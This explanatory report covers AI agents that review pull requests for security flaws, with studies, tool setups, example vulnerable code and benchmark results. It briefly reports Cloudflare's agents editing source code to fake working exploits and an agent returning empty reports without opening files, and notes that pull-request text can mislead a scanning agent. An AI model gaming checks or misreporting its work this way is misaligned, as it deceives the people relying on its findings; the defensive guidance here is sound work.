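Both figures also describe older tools. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* predates the models released in 2026. Newer models are much better at writing code that works, but the 2025 result is a reason not to assume that security improves at the same pace. A team can measure its own agent on a public benchmark. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) cites two suitable ones: SecureVibeBench, which puts coding agents in realistic vulnerability scenarios, and A.S.E, which tests generated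 code at the level of a whole repository.

It is harder to tell whether an AI-written change is less secure than a comparable human one. Singer says that AI-assisted code at Spotify isn't inherently worse and that the pace of change strains quality controls. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly as AI use grew. Faros found 29% more bugs per pull request, but the pull requests were also about 50% larger.

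None of these measures would reveal an access-control flaw that no one has exploited. An invoice search without its `customer` condition works for customers who use it as intended. It causes no outage, and developers have no reason to undo it until someone notices that they can read another customer's invoices.

### How reviewers treat agents' security work

Some agent pull requests are about security, such as those that fix a vulnerability or add a login check. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for these among 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened in 2,807 GitHub repositories, nearly all in the first three quarters of 2025. A keyword search found 2,598 candidates, and the researchers confirmed 1,293 by hand, or 3.85% of all the pull requests. By the time of the study, 1,130 of the confirmed ones had been merged or rejected.

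| Agent | Merged, security | Merged, other | Median hours to close, security | Median hours to close, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% | 5.13 | 1.71 |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% | 23.76 | 7.68 |
| Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% | 18.32 | 12.87 |
| All five | 61.5% | 77.3% | 3.92 | 0.11 |

In the bottom row, maintainers merged agents' security pull requests 16 percentage points less often than their other ones and took 35 times as long over them, but most of that difference comes from the mix of agents rather than from wariness about security work. Codex opened about two-thirds of all the pull requests but few of the security ones, and people usually merged its work within minutes, so it dominates the "other" columns. No single agent has a gap in merge rate as wide as the combined one,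 and two had their security work merged slightly more often than their other work.

Siddiq and colleagues also grouped the pull requests by the number of words in their descriptions. Among those with short and medium descriptions, they found no significant difference in merge rate between security pull requests and the rest. Among those with long descriptions, maintainers merged 53.4% of the security pull requests and 60.2% of the others, taking a median of 16.5 hours over the security ones and 5.7 hours over the others. So maintainers still showed some extra caution towards security pull requests with long descriptions, which were most of the security pull requests.

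In the same repositories, maintainers merged 79.2% of the 634 human-written security pull requests that the researchers confirmed, after a median of 7 hours. They accepted agents' security pull requests less often and closed them sooner, merging only 54% of those meant to fix a vulnerability. Some of the rejected fixes were surely wrong or unnecessary, but rejecting any sound ones left a flaw in place.

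The study measures how people respond to changes that are clearly about security. The invoice search wouldn't be one of them. Its description would mention a search box, so a reviewer with three minutes would have no particular reason to slow down.

### What gives way in each of the older checks

Code owners run out of attention first, because the ownership file sends every change in a folder to the same few people, however many changes there are. Lulla and colleagues found that adopting such a file mostly moved reviewing work onto the owners, and AI multiplies that work. Requiring an owner's approval doesn't help much, since an owner can approve a change after three minutes as easily as after 16. Familiarity with agents may make this worse. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which reviewers of agent pull requests approved more and commented less over time.

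Review has also depended on authors understanding their own changes. A developer who writes the invoice query by hand has to think about which rows it should return, and can answer when the owner asks why there is no condition on `customer`. A developer who asked an agent for a search box may never have considered the question, so the owner may be the first person to read the code closely, with less time for it than before. *Level Up!* reports that developers named poor stewardship by authors as one source of their growing review burden, alongside the number and size of pull requests. Faros says AI-written code tends to be tidy and well named, which makes its mistakes harder to spot. This is the company's opinion, not a measurement, but it is plausible because messy code can warn a reviewer to look more closely.

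Linters and static analysis cope with the volume itself, since five times as much code mostly means more computer time. The trouble starts with triage, the work of deciding which findings are real, how serious they are and who fixes them. Suppose the billing team's tools give one warning for every 200 changed lines, and each takes five minutes to judge:

- 150 pull requests of 100 lines produce 75 warnings, which take about 6 hours a week.
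- 750 pull requests of 150 lines produce about 560 warnings, which take about 47 hours.

The eight reviewers have 40 hours between them, and the warnings alone would use all of it, leaving no time to read pull requests. If the tools were as precise as Semgrep was on Firouzi and Ghafari's programs, nearly half of those hours would go on false positives. The team can turn off the noisier rules, but it will lose some real findings too.

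Triage wouldn't help with flaws that the tools never report. A tool that finds a third of the flaws misses 2 a week when the team writes 3, and 10 when it writes 15. The rules can also become outdated as new code is added. LinearB found that AI-written changes add more new code and rework less existing code. If an agent writes a new version of `clean` for every feature, the people who are already behind on reviews must also keep updating the list of sanitizers.

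## How to set up an agent that scans every pull request

In August 2025, Anthropic released an open-source tool that uses its Claude model to check new pull requests for security flaws and posts its findings as comments. The tool runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated jobs. The announcement, *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2025), describes two flaws in the company's own code that Anthropic said the tool had caught before release. One would have let an attacker run commands through a small web server inside an internal tool. The other, in a system for managing credentials, could have let an attacker send requests to servers they couldn't reach directly.

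Other companies followed in 2026. Cursor published the designs of four security agents it was running on its own code. In April, Anthropic opened Claude Security, a hosted scanner, to its enterprise customers (Anthropic, *Claude Security is now in public beta*, 2026). GitHub released AI Scan for general use on October 15. Six days later, Claude Security began checking every change after an initial full scan (Cornelißen, *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf*, 2026). Smith reported on December 2 that Claude Security now connects to GitHub Actions, which puts its findings and suggested repairs in the pull request (*When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*, 2026).

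A team that builds its own scanner can start small. The internet company Cloudflare runs a large scanner on its own code. Its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) recommends starting with three stages: one maps the code, one looks for flaws, and a separate agent checks the findings. It suggests adding anything else only when the lack of it is slowing the team down. A team that buys a scanner makes most of the same choices through its settings.

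### When the scan runs

Anthropic's action scans a pull request once by default, so it does not check code the developer pushes afterwards, including a hurried fix for the first finding. A team can have it scan every commit, but Anthropic's documentation page, *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, warns that this may produce more false positives on pull requests with many commits.

The scanning agent from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, skips draft pull requests. According to AWS's *Review code security findings in GitHub pull requests*, it starts when the developer marks the pull request as ready for review, and scans again after new commits. This seems a good default, because drafts change a lot and nobody can merge them. Developers who want an earlier warning can run Anthropic's or Cursor's review as a command on their own machines.

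Some teams scan only risky paths. The workflow file in Glama's *Claude Security Review* starts a scan only if the change touches Python, JavaScript or TypeScript files, or folders named `api`, `auth` or `middleware`. This avoids paying to scan a spelling fix in the documentation, but it also skips a change to a server configuration file that makes the database public. Listing what to leave out, such as images and documentation, is safer than listing what to include, because the scanner then covers new folders automatically.

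According to Cornelißen, Claude Security instead checks every change, and how thoroughly it does so depends on the change's risk and size. That saves money, but the risk estimate can be wrong too, so it would be worth rescanning a few of the lightly checked changes in full.

### What the agent can read

The agent should start from the diff and have read access to the whole repository, so that it can look up functions like `clean` and may notice a missing permission check. In *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026), Peter Stöckli, who audits open-source software at GitHub Security Lab, says that language models are especially good at finding inconsistencies, such as an access check that is missing from one page but present on similar ones. If every other page in the billing folder calls `require_customer` and the new search doesn't, an agent can spot this only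 by reading the other pages.

GitLab reviews its own code with an agent that compares each change with the project's usual ways of checking input, logins and errors. According to GitLab's *Automated MR Security Reviewer*, the agent first gathers the diff, the comments and any linked issues, which explain what the change is for. It then searches the project for those usual checks before reviewing the change.

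An agent can have access to the whole repository without loading it all at once. Cloudflare keeps each agent's reading below 25% of its model's context window, because a model starts making things up when the window fills up. For some applications, the agent needs access to more than one repository, since the permission check may be in another service. Anthropic lets Claude Security customers connect up to eight repositories in one project.

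Prompts also differ in which flaws they count as part of the pull request. *security-review.md*, the file behind Anthropic's review command, limits the agent to problems that the pull request adds and excludes existing ones. Cursor's published template, *Find vulnerabilities*, covers flaws that the change introduces or exposes. Cursor's wording is better because an agent following Anthropic's could reasonably dismiss a flaw in an old, unused query that the change connects to a search box. GitHub's code scanning rule misses the same case.

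### Instructions and the threat model

A threat model is a written account of what an application must protect, from whom, and where attackers can reach it. It can be a few sentences inside the agent's instructions. The billing team might begin with this:

```
Look for security flaws that this pull request adds or exposes.

Customers log in and may see only their own invoices. Assume the attacker has an ordinary customer account. Only staff can change the server's settings, so treat those settings as trusted.

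For each suspected flaw, the agent should follow the attacker's input to the place where it does harm, reading the functions on the way, even those outside the diff. It should also compare the change with similar pages to see whether it lacks a check they have.

Report a flaw only if you can give the file and line, describe an attack,
and explain why the existing safeguards don't stop it.
Leave outdated packages to the dependency scanner.
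```

The second paragraph is the threat model. The agent might work out from other pages that invoices are private, but it is safer to write this down. The line about server settings prevents a common false positive, in which the "attacker" already controls the machine.

For a larger application, an agent can write the first draft. GitHub Security Lab's agents list the components, the points where data enters and the actions open to users, and record what most of these are for. Stöckli gives the example of a library function that runs commands. If that is its purpose, it isn't a flaw in itself and becomes exploitable only if untrusted data can reach it. His team rarely discards the agents' lists but sometimes adds information from elsewhere. Someone who knows the billing system should correct the draft, since the code may not show which pages are behind a company network.

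Stöckli found that adding instructions after every disappointing scan can backfire. Older models needed more guidance for the same task, but too many instructions can make current models explore too little. His team tests prompts against each other and discards any addition that doesn't help. Cursor's prompt is short. Snyk, which sells competing tools, describes it as a role, a goal, a four-step method and a list of priorities.

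### The search for flaws

The simplest approach uses one agent to look for all kinds of flaws. In Anthropic's command, that agent first looks at how the project already handles security, compares the new code with that, and then traces data from users to sensitive operations. On the invoice search, it would find that other queries are parameterized but this one isn't, then trace `title` from the request to the database.

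Large scanners split the work into smaller tasks. Cloudflare assigns a separate agent to each class of attack, and the agent that maps the code can add classes that apply only to that repository. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* explains that GitHub Security Lab runs the same small task on every component, partly because small tasks are easier to control and debug. Stöckli says that the best way to divide an audit varies between models, so a division that worked last year may need to be reconsidered.

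Cloudflare's agents also run code, compiling fragments and attacking them in a sandbox, an isolated space where a crash does no harm. Cloudflare says this improved quality more than anything else it tried, but it takes time. A full scan of a complex repository can take hours, and the longest took just over 14, so Cloudflare runs these scans periodically and recommends smaller systems for pull requests.

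Cloudflare also gave its agents access to Semgrep, but they never used it in a month of runs. A team that wants static analysis should therefore run it as a separate check rather than rely on the agent to call it.

### Trying to disprove each finding

An agent is a poor judge of whether a flaw it has just reported is real. In a close reading of Anthropic's tools on nikiforovall.blog (2026), the software engineer Oleksii Nikiforov argues that an agent reviewing its own output tends to keep what it wrote, even when told to be critical. A new agent that sees only the finding and the code isn't influenced by the first agent's reasoning.

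Anthropic's command starts one such agent for each suspected flaw. This second agent reads the code without running anything and gives the finding a confidence score from 1 to 10. The command then drops every finding that scores below 8. A fixed number is easier to adjust than an instruction to keep the good findings, but a cut-off of 8 discards some findings that are likely to be real by the same scale, on which "high confidence" begins at 7. A team could send severe findings that score 6 or 7 to a private list and check a few each week to see whether the cut-off is discarding real flaws.

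The second agent can also make the opposite mistake and reject a real injection because it assumes, without opening the function, that `clean` restricts the title. Both agents should therefore have to provide the same evidence. To reject a finding, the second agent should have to name the file and line of the safeguard that stops the attack.

Findings that come with a working attack need protection against cheating. Cloudflare's agents have edited the source code to make their exploit work, then reported the bug they had created. The company now requires a test that demonstrates the flaw on the unedited code. Ordinary software, not a model, first confirms that the files in the report exist. An agent must also state who the attacker is and what boundary the attack crosses before it can file anything. This removes empty findings, such as a report that someone with permission to write to the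 database can write to it.

### Merging duplicates and setting severity

Two agents may describe the same flaw in different words, and one agent may word it differently after a later commit. Comparing every pair of findings soon becomes expensive, since 200 findings make 19,900 pairs. Cloudflare uses ordinary code to pick out findings that share files, functions or unusual words. An agent then compares only those findings and considers whether a single fix would close them all.

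That test works well on the invoice search. Suppose the query inserts the visitor's text directly into the SQL and also lacks a condition on `customer`. Both flaws are on the same line, so a tool that matched findings by location would merge them. The developer might then fix the injection, mark the comment as resolved and leave the other flaw in place. Parameterizing the query doesn't stop customers from reading each other's invoices, so the two flaws need separate findings.

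Severity should depend on what an attacker gains and how easily. In Anthropic's instructions, a high-severity flaw is directly exploitable and leads to something like stolen data, a bypassed login or an attacker running code on the server. A medium-severity flaw does significant harm, but only under particular conditions. The agent doesn't report low-severity flaws. Severity also depends on the threat model. The search without its `customer` condition is a serious flaw on a page for customers, but it may be correct on a page for the accounts department.

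### Where the report goes

A useful finding gives the developer enough to check it without repeating the agent's investigation:

```
HIGH: Customers can read each other's invoices
billing/search.py, line 2

Problem: The query selects invoices by title but not by customer.
Attack: A customer logs in and searches for "January". The results
include other customers' January invoices.
Safeguards checked: The other four pages in billing/ call
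require_customer. This page does not.
Fix: Call require_customer and add the customer to the query.
```

Most products post findings as comments on the affected lines. AWS's agent collects them into one review with a summary at the top, so the developer gets a single notification. GitHub says that when Copilot reviews a pull request again, it hides findings unrelated to the latest changes. Anyone can read the comments in a public repository, so findings about code that is already in use should go to a private channel.

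The agent's report also has to distinguish a clean scan from a failed one. Cloudflare found that an AI provider's error message sometimes arrives as ordinary text, which makes a failed scan look like a finished one with no findings. If that scan were a required check, it would pass. AWS's agent posts a comment when it starts and another when it finds nothing. A team should treat a missing or malformed report as a failure and track how many occur.

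### Cursor's reviewer

Cursor already had an AI reviewer called Bugbot, which looks for bugs in general. *Securing our codebase with autonomous agents* (McPeak) gives two reasons why the company built another. Cursor couldn't adjust Bugbot's instructions to its own threat model, and it wanted to block merges over security findings without also blocking them over every code quality issue.

The new reviewer runs as one of several agents on each change. They all report through a shared tool, which runs only when an agent calls it and does three jobs:

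- It stores every finding, so the security team can follow results over time and adjust when the agents run.
- It passes new findings to a classifier, a small Google model called Gemini Flash 2.5, which decides whether two differently worded reports describe the same problem.
- It sends findings to the messaging service Slack in a standard format, and lets people dismiss or postpone them.

Without this shared store, each agent would need its own connection to Slack, and one agent could report a finding that someone had already dismissed when another agent reported it.

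Cursor gave the reviewer authority in stages. At first its findings went to a private Slack channel that only the security team watched. Once the team was confident that the reviewer was finding real problems, the team turned on comments in pull requests, and later a check that can block a merge. Wrong findings during the first stage took some of the security team's time but didn't bother developers. The same order would suit most teams, although the decision to block merges needs its own tests.

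Cursor reports that its security agents review more than 3,000 of its own pull requests a week and catch more than 200 vulnerabilities, or about one for every 15 pull requests. At that rate, the billing team's 750 pull requests a week would produce about 50 findings. Checking them at five minutes each would take about four hours, compared with 47 hours for the static analysis warnings in the earlier hypothetical example.

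Cursor reported these figures itself, without a count of false positives or a breakdown by severity. In the same post, it says the reviewer prevented "hundreds of issues" from reaching production in two months, which is hard to reconcile with 200 a week, or about 1,700 over that period. Perhaps the weekly figure was a recent peak, or it included findings from the other agents, or some findings turned out not to need a fix.

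Cursor now sells a version of this reviewer. According to Cursor's *Security Review*, customers can switch individual checks on or off, add their own instructions and see what share of findings developers fixed. A language model classifies each finding as fixed or not based on later changes. The fix rate helps show whether developers take the findings seriously, but it doesn't measure precision, because developers sometimes change harmless code to satisfy a reviewer.

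### Anthropic's action and its written rules

Anthropic's action and its review command use the same analysis, and much of their behaviour comes from rules about what not to report. Nikiforov found that just over half of the command's instructions, by character count, concern exclusions, while about a fifth describe security flaws. He thinks this balance is right because the model can already recognise SQL injection. Each exclusion rule was probably added because an earlier version produced a silly finding.

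There are 18 outright exclusions and 12 precedents, which are judgements on recurring cases. One precedent is that code running in the visitor's browser doesn't need to check permissions, because the server must do so anyway. These rules remove a lot of noise, but some would also hide flaws that matter to particular teams.

| Rule | A real flaw it could hide |
|---|---|
| Don't report attacks that only overload the service | A search that one visitor can make run forever |
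| Don't report unsafe redirects unless extremely confident | The faulty check that sends visitors to evil.com |
| Treat long random identifiers as impossible to guess | An invoice page that anyone with a forwarded link can open |
| Don't report outdated packages | A vulnerable package, if the team has no dependency scanner |

The first row covers many of the flaws that Pourleyli and colleagues' agents confirmed in files where Bandit and Semgrep had found nothing. A team that relies on the action's default rules would still miss most flaws of that kind. The team can change this by giving the action a file of custom filtering rules and another of extra search instructions.

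Long lists of rules seem to conflict with Stöckli's warning about too many instructions, but a team can keep the exclusions out of the search and apply them only in the second pass. Anthropic's command uses them in both passes, while AWS applies a team's notes about its code only after the initial analysis. A team can write up to 20 of these notes, for example to say that a certain internal system is trustworthy. A mistaken note can hide a real flaw, as can a mistaken sanitizer in a Semgrep rule.

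The action's documentation still lists Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, as the default model. Anthropic has released much stronger models since, so anyone who copies the sample configuration should choose the model explicitly. Even then, Anthropic's *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code* recommends using the tool to complement human review and existing security practices, not replace them.

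### GitHub's AI Scan

AI Scan requires much less setup. An organization turns it on, and GitHub chooses the model and writes the instructions. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*, the scan runs when a pull request opens and after each new commit. It can search the rest of the repository before reporting anything, and it doesn't need to build the program first. Most findings come with a suggested fix.

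It is mainly meant to fill gaps in CodeQL, so it runs only when a pull request contains code that CodeQL doesn't cover, such as the web language PHP, shell scripts, or the Dockerfiles and Terraform files that set up servers. The invoice search is in Python, which CodeQL covers, so AI Scan wouldn't run on a pull request that contained only Python, and a team couldn't rely on it for a second opinion on that code.

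The documented categories are also narrower than their names suggest. "Broken access control" covers unsafe file paths, forged requests from other websites and unsafe redirects. A missing condition on `customer` isn't on the list. Pogorelec reports that the scanner also looks for flaws in business logic, so it may catch some cases like this, but a team should test that with its own example.

AI Scan's findings are only advisory, and it skips pull requests from forks and from Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages. It also stops producing findings if the organization reaches a fixed spending limit, so somebody should watch the budget. Findings resume when an administrator raises the limit or a new billing period begins.

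### Several reviewers on one change

Two runs of the same agent often find different flaws. Cloudflare says a single run of its early scanner found only about half the bugs that turned up over several runs, and mostly the simpler ones. Using different models also helps. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a GitHub test on 219 proposed changes. With a budget of $3 per review, two models together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best arrangement with one model.

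Copilot's code review now comes in three tiers, each using several reviewers working independently. GitHub's own figures cover bugs of every kind, not just security flaws.

| Tier | Reviewers | How Copilot filters their findings | Estimated share of issues caught | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | By voting | 57% | about 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | 3 | Another reviewer checks them | 61% | about 4 minutes | $1.18 |
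| Max | 8, across three models | Another reviewer checks and combines them | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

GitHub tested the first two tiers on 1.4 million pull requests but tested Max on only 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft, so comparisons with Max are rough. About 75% of Balanced's comments pointed to real issues, the highest share of the three.

Voting tends to discard subtle security flaws that only one reviewer notices. Suppose four reviewers work independently and a finding needs two votes. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing an obvious flaw, the chance of at least two votes is 82%. If each has a 20% chance of noticing a subtle flaw, that chance falls to 18%. The chance that at least one reviewer notices the subtle flaw is 59%, so in most of those cases only one does and the finding is dropped. In practice, reviewers that share a model tend to miss the same flaws,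 which would change these percentages, but voting would still discard subtle findings.

An additional reviewer avoids this by judging each finding on its evidence. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. The additional reviewer could check another file, which showed that the app already handled missing products, so Copilot had a reason to drop the warning.

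Anthropic also has a larger security tool, a plugin for Claude Code, which uses votes differently. According to nikiforovall.blog, any one agent can raise a finding, and three others then vote on whether it is real. One examines whether an attacker can reach the code, another what harm would follow, and the third whether existing defences stop the attack. Ordinary code counts the votes and keeps a finding only if all three arrive and at least two are in favour. At the highest setting, a new panel must also approve any finding that received only two votes in favour. This suits security better than counting how many agents noticed the flaw, but it adds at least three agent runs for every suspicion. It would make sense for the billing team to use one searcher and one checker on ordinary changes, and to save the larger panel for logins, payments and permissions.

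### Safe settings

The scanning agent needs to read code and write comments. On GitHub Actions, that takes two permissions:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  pull-requests: write
```

The scanning agent doesn't need permission to change code, and it shouldn't have passwords for live systems. Its tools should be limited too. Anthropic's command can search and read files, run a few Git commands that show the history, and start helper agents. In the larger plugin, only the agent that writes repairs can edit files, and it works in a temporary copy while a different agent checks the result. Some of the plugin's other agents can run commands, though, and only a written instruction keeps them from running the project's code, which is much less reliable than withholding the permission.

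The scanner should read its rules from the main branch, not the pull request. Otherwise a developer could, on purpose or by accident, add an exclusion that hides flaws in the same pull request. AWS's agent reads its filtering file from the main branch, and AI Scan ignores instruction files in the repository. Administrators can also stop Copilot's reviews from using custom instructions. The sample configuration for Anthropic's action loads the pull request's version of the code, so a team that adds a custom rules file should use a separate step to fetch that file from the main branch.

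Changes to the scanner should get a security review. Cursor puts every change to its security tools through its normal review and deployment process. The billing team's CODEOWNERS file already sends changes in `/.github/` to the security team. Anthropic's sample always uses the newest version of the action. GitHub's AI Scan treats outside actions without a fixed version as a supply chain risk, so it would be better to name an exact version and update it deliberately.

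Pull requests from strangers need the strictest limits. Text inside a change can mislead the agent, and Anthropic warns that its GitHub action isn't hardened against this and should review only trusted pull requests. The company recommends a GitHub setting that holds all automated jobs on an outside contributor's pull request until a maintainer approves them. The maintainer should read the change before approving, which on a busy public project may take up much of the time the scanner was supposed to save.

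## How agents and older tools compare on the same code

### One pull request, four checks

The pull request in this example is invented. A developer on the billing team adds a page that lets customers export an invoice as a PDF:

```python
@app.get("/billing/export")
@login_required
def export_invoice():
    started = time.time()
    number = request.args["number"]
    sql = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = '" + number + "'"
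    invoice = db.execute(sql).fetchone()
    return make_pdf(invoice)
```

The code has three faults. Nothing uses the variable `started`. The code inserts the visitor's text directly into a SQL query. The page requires a login but never checks that the invoice belongs to the customer who asked for it, so anyone with an account can download someone else's invoice by changing the number in the address.

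The linter finishes first and reports `started`. Static analysis follows `number` from the request into `sql` and on to `db.execute`, and reports SQL injection. The developer deletes the variable and parameterizes the query:

```python
    invoice = db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ?", (number,)).fetchone()
```

Both tools now pass the change, and any customer can still export any invoice.

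Because the file is in `/billing/`, GitHub asks the payments team for a review. Someone on that team may remember that invoice pages must check who is requesting them. But the diff shows a short, tidy function, and the flaw is a missing line. Reviewers in the Zurich experiments often missed even visible flaws, so the team can't count on an owner to spot this one.

The scanning agent opens the other files in the folder. The pages for viewing, paying and disputing an invoice all contain the line `require_customer(invoice.customer)`, which stops the request unless the logged-in customer owns the invoice. The export page doesn't have it. To confirm the flaw, the agent writes a test with two accounts:

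```python
def test_export_refuses_other_customers():
    lee = login("lee")
    kim = login("kim")
    number = make_invoice(customer="lee")
    assert lee.get("/billing/export?number=" + number).status_code == 200
    assert kim.get("/billing/export?number=" + number).status_code == 403
```

The first assertion confirms that the page works, since a page that refused everyone would also refuse Kim. The second assertion fails on the developer's version because Kim receives Lee's invoice. The developer adds the missing line, and the test passes. The team keeps the test so that it will fail if anyone later removes the check.

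A runnable test is much more persuasive than a written explanation. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents ReproCue, a system that writes programs to trigger the bugs an AI reviewer has reported in Linux. Kernel maintainers confirmed 69.4% of the reports that came with such a program, compared with 9.3% of the AI reviewer's text-only reports. Part of the gap is due to selection, because ReproCue produced a working program for only 49 of 100 reports, and a bug that can be triggered is more likely to be real. Still, a maintainer can run a program in minutes, while checking a written report may mean working out how to trigger the bug from scratch.

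### Turning the finding into a rule

The agent's finding is about one page, but it also reveals a convention that the team can enforce: every invoice page must call `require_customer`. A short Semgrep rule does this:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: invoice-page-without-owner-check
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: This billing page never calls require_customer
    paths:
      include:
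        - billing/*.py
    patterns:
      - pattern: |
          @app.$METHOD(...)
          def $PAGE(...):
              ...
      - pattern-not: |
          @app.$METHOD(...)
          def $PAGE(...):
              ...
              require_customer(...)
              ...
```

The first pattern matches every page in the billing folder, and the second excludes those that make the call. The team should check that the rule reports the original export page and passes the repaired one, then run it once over the existing code in case an older page has the same flaw.

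After that, the rule checks every later pull request in seconds without a model. An agent can write the first draft. Some of the researchers behind a benchmark described below have already built a system, KNighter, in which a language model writes static analysis checks, as Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*

The rule will also report some harmless pages, such as one that lists tax rates but no invoices, so developers need a way to record exceptions. The agent still has to look for calls that check the wrong invoice.

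### Pull requests that introduced real flaws

The invented example gives each check a fault it is suited to catch. Real tests are less tidy, and few run agents and static analysis on the same pull requests. The two most useful recent tests included only agents, but they used code changes that had actually introduced vulnerabilities.

The newer study, *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026), comes from Airbnb. It started with flaws that outside bug hunters, hired testers and Airbnb engineers had reported and developers had since fixed. For 40 of these, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri identified the pull request that had introduced the flaw. An agent with the same instructions as Airbnb's live reviewer then read each pull request without being told whether it contained a flaw. A second model judged whether acting on the agent's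 findings would have largely fixed the known flaw.

The agent found 52.5% of the flaws when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 32.5% on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 17.5% on Anthropic's Opus 4.7. With 40 pull requests and one run each, only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is statistically clear. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, so the scoring may have favored its own findings.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also had the models search the code as it stood just before each fix, using 49 flaws from the same collection. Recall rose to 61%, 71% and 37%. The agents had some help in this task, because they started from a list of files and their instructions included worked examples of flaws common at Airbnb. But they also made roughly twice as many searches and file reads as they had on the pull requests. On 12 of the 40 pull requests, Opus 4.7 returned an empty report without opening a file. Most of those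 were small changes, such as a one-line parameter edit or a new feature setting, and the researchers say access-control flaws often enter the code in changes like these.

The agents' instructions probably explain some of the empty reports. Airbnb instructs its pull request reviewer to miss a theoretical problem rather than add noise, and to leave out findings below 70% confidence. This keeps developers willing to read the comments, but it also leaves out real flaws that the agent was unsure about. An easy improvement would be to reject an empty report unless the agent has at least opened the changed files and the code that calls them.

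Other misses came from weak reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 sometimes found suspicious code, saw a permission check on a neighbouring method, and stopped without confirming that the check covered the suspicious code. On the invoice export, this would mean seeing `require_customer` on the viewing page and treating the export page as safe too. In another case, the code let anyone trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user. GPT-5.5 explained the attack, but Sonnet described the same code as unconventional coding.

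Newer models did much better on a larger test, SecPRBench. Yang and colleagues built it from 265 changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine C, C++ and Rust projects, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. For most of the changes, they confirmed the flaw by running the same attack on the code before the change, after it, and after the repair. Each agent received the diff, the commit message and the repository, and got credit only if Anthropic's Opus 5.5 judged that the agent had explained the cause of the flaw.

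| Model | Recall | Estimated cost per change | Minutes per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | $4.99 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | $0.83 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | $0.02 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 |

The top four models are statistically tied, although GLM 5.3 cost about eleven times as much per change as Opus 5.5. All eight models together found 91% of the flaws and missed 23. With the same tools and effort setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 sol found 20 percentage points more of the flaws than GPT-5.6 sol, whose documentation dates from July 2026. A team that tested its scanner that summer and hasn't changed the model since is probably missing flaws that a newer one would catch.

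These figures are higher than Airbnb's partly because the models are newer, but the tasks and instructions also differ. Many of the SecPRBench flaws are memory errors in systems code, while Airbnb's reports contained many authorization flaws. The agents running in Claude Code were told to report every plausible failure and say how sure they were, which is almost the opposite of Airbnb's instructions. This raises recall but usually lowers precision, which neither study measured. With Opus 5.5, the first finding in the report was the right one for only about half of the changes. A developer who read only that finding would miss about a third of the flaws the agent had found.

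In 68% of the cases where an agent missed a flaw, it reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong cause. For example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left part of the program pointing at memory it had already released, which an attacker may be able to exploit. All eight agents reported something in that file, but four described a memory leak, in which the program merely fails to release memory. A developer who believed that report could try to fix the supposed leak and leave the real flaw in place.

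Specialized security software didn't reliably help. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall by 8.3 points, mostly because it returned nothing on some changes, and cost about five times as much per change. Anthropic's Defending Code harness, a reference program for security reviews, raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points, but it cost about ten times as much as usual and produced more findings. For the flaws that only this harness found, each successful report contained more than a dozen findings, so someone would have had to pick out the correct one.

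The 2024 study of five static analysis tools used similar material, so its results can be roughly compared with the agents' results. The best of those tools warned of the right broad type of flaw in 38% of cases. The best agent found about three-quarters of the flaws under a stricter standard, which required it to explain the actual cause. The projects and methods differ, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

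All these collections share a bias, however, because they contain only flaws that got past the projects' checks at the time. Flaws that a linter or static analysis tool had already stopped are missing, so the results show how well agents find the remaining flaws, but not whether an agent could replace the older tools.

### Access-control flaws across whole applications

The invoice export has an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), a flaw in which the application gives a visitor whatever object they name, here an invoice, without checking that they may have it. In August 2026, Semgrep (2026) tested three products on IDORs alone, using four repositories in which people had labelled 275 places in the code as flawed or safe. One was its own product, Multimodal, which combines static analysis with a language model. The other two were Anthropic's Claude Security, running on the Mythos model,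 and OpenAI's Codex Security.

Multimodal had a recall of 59.9% and a precision of 57.5%. Claude Security had a recall of 13.9% and a precision of 80.1%, and Codex Security had a recall of 11.3%. For every 100 real flaws, Multimodal would report about 60 of them along with 44 false ones, while Claude Security would report about 14 with 3 or 4 false ones. A small team with no time for triage might reasonably prefer the second list, but most of the flaws would still be in the code.

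Semgrep, which sells Multimodal, doesn't explain how it chose the 275 labelled places. If many of them came from its own earlier scans, the recall figures would favour its product. The result is still a useful warning, because readers can easily take a short, accurate list of findings to mean that the application has no other flaws.

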